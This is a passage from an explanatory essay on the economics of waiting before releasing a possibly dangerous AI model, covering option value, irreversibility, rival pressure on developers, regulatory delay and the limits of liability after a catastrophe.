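Waiting is worth $8.2 billion more than publishing immediately, although publishing immediately looked worthwhile. Even if the tests caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would still be worth $11.2 billion. Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, when they applied it to decisions such as whether to dam a canyon.

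The case for waiting depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after only $5 billion of harm, releasing it at once would be worth $17.5 billion, and waiting would be a mistake.

In the first case, a developer that received all the benefits and paid for all the harm would wait without any law. A real developer may not wait. Suppose its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer would earn $5 billion if the model is safe but could lose at most $20 billion if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth $2.5 billion to the developer. Waiting would avoid the possible loss, but if a rival would take half the developer's earnings during the delay, waiting is worth only $2.25 billion, so the developer publishes. Nine times out of ten the model causes no harm, and then nobody can sue the developer for having taken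 the risk.

An authority that could delay the release could make every developer wait, so none would lose its place to a domestic rival. But it might delay too long, and some harms from delay are also irreversible, for instance if patients die before a model helps to find a treatment. Waiting is better in this example because the tests improve within six months. If they didn't, the authority would face the same uncertain decision later.

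### When no court may be left

Weil notes that a catastrophe could leave the legal system unable to function, in which case victims could not sue. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate.

The threat of damages adds nothing to a developer's caution about such an event, because its owners and staff would lose their own lives and property whether or not the law made them liable. That is already a powerful reason for care, but it doesn't help if they believe that their model is safe or that a less careful rival will build it anyway.
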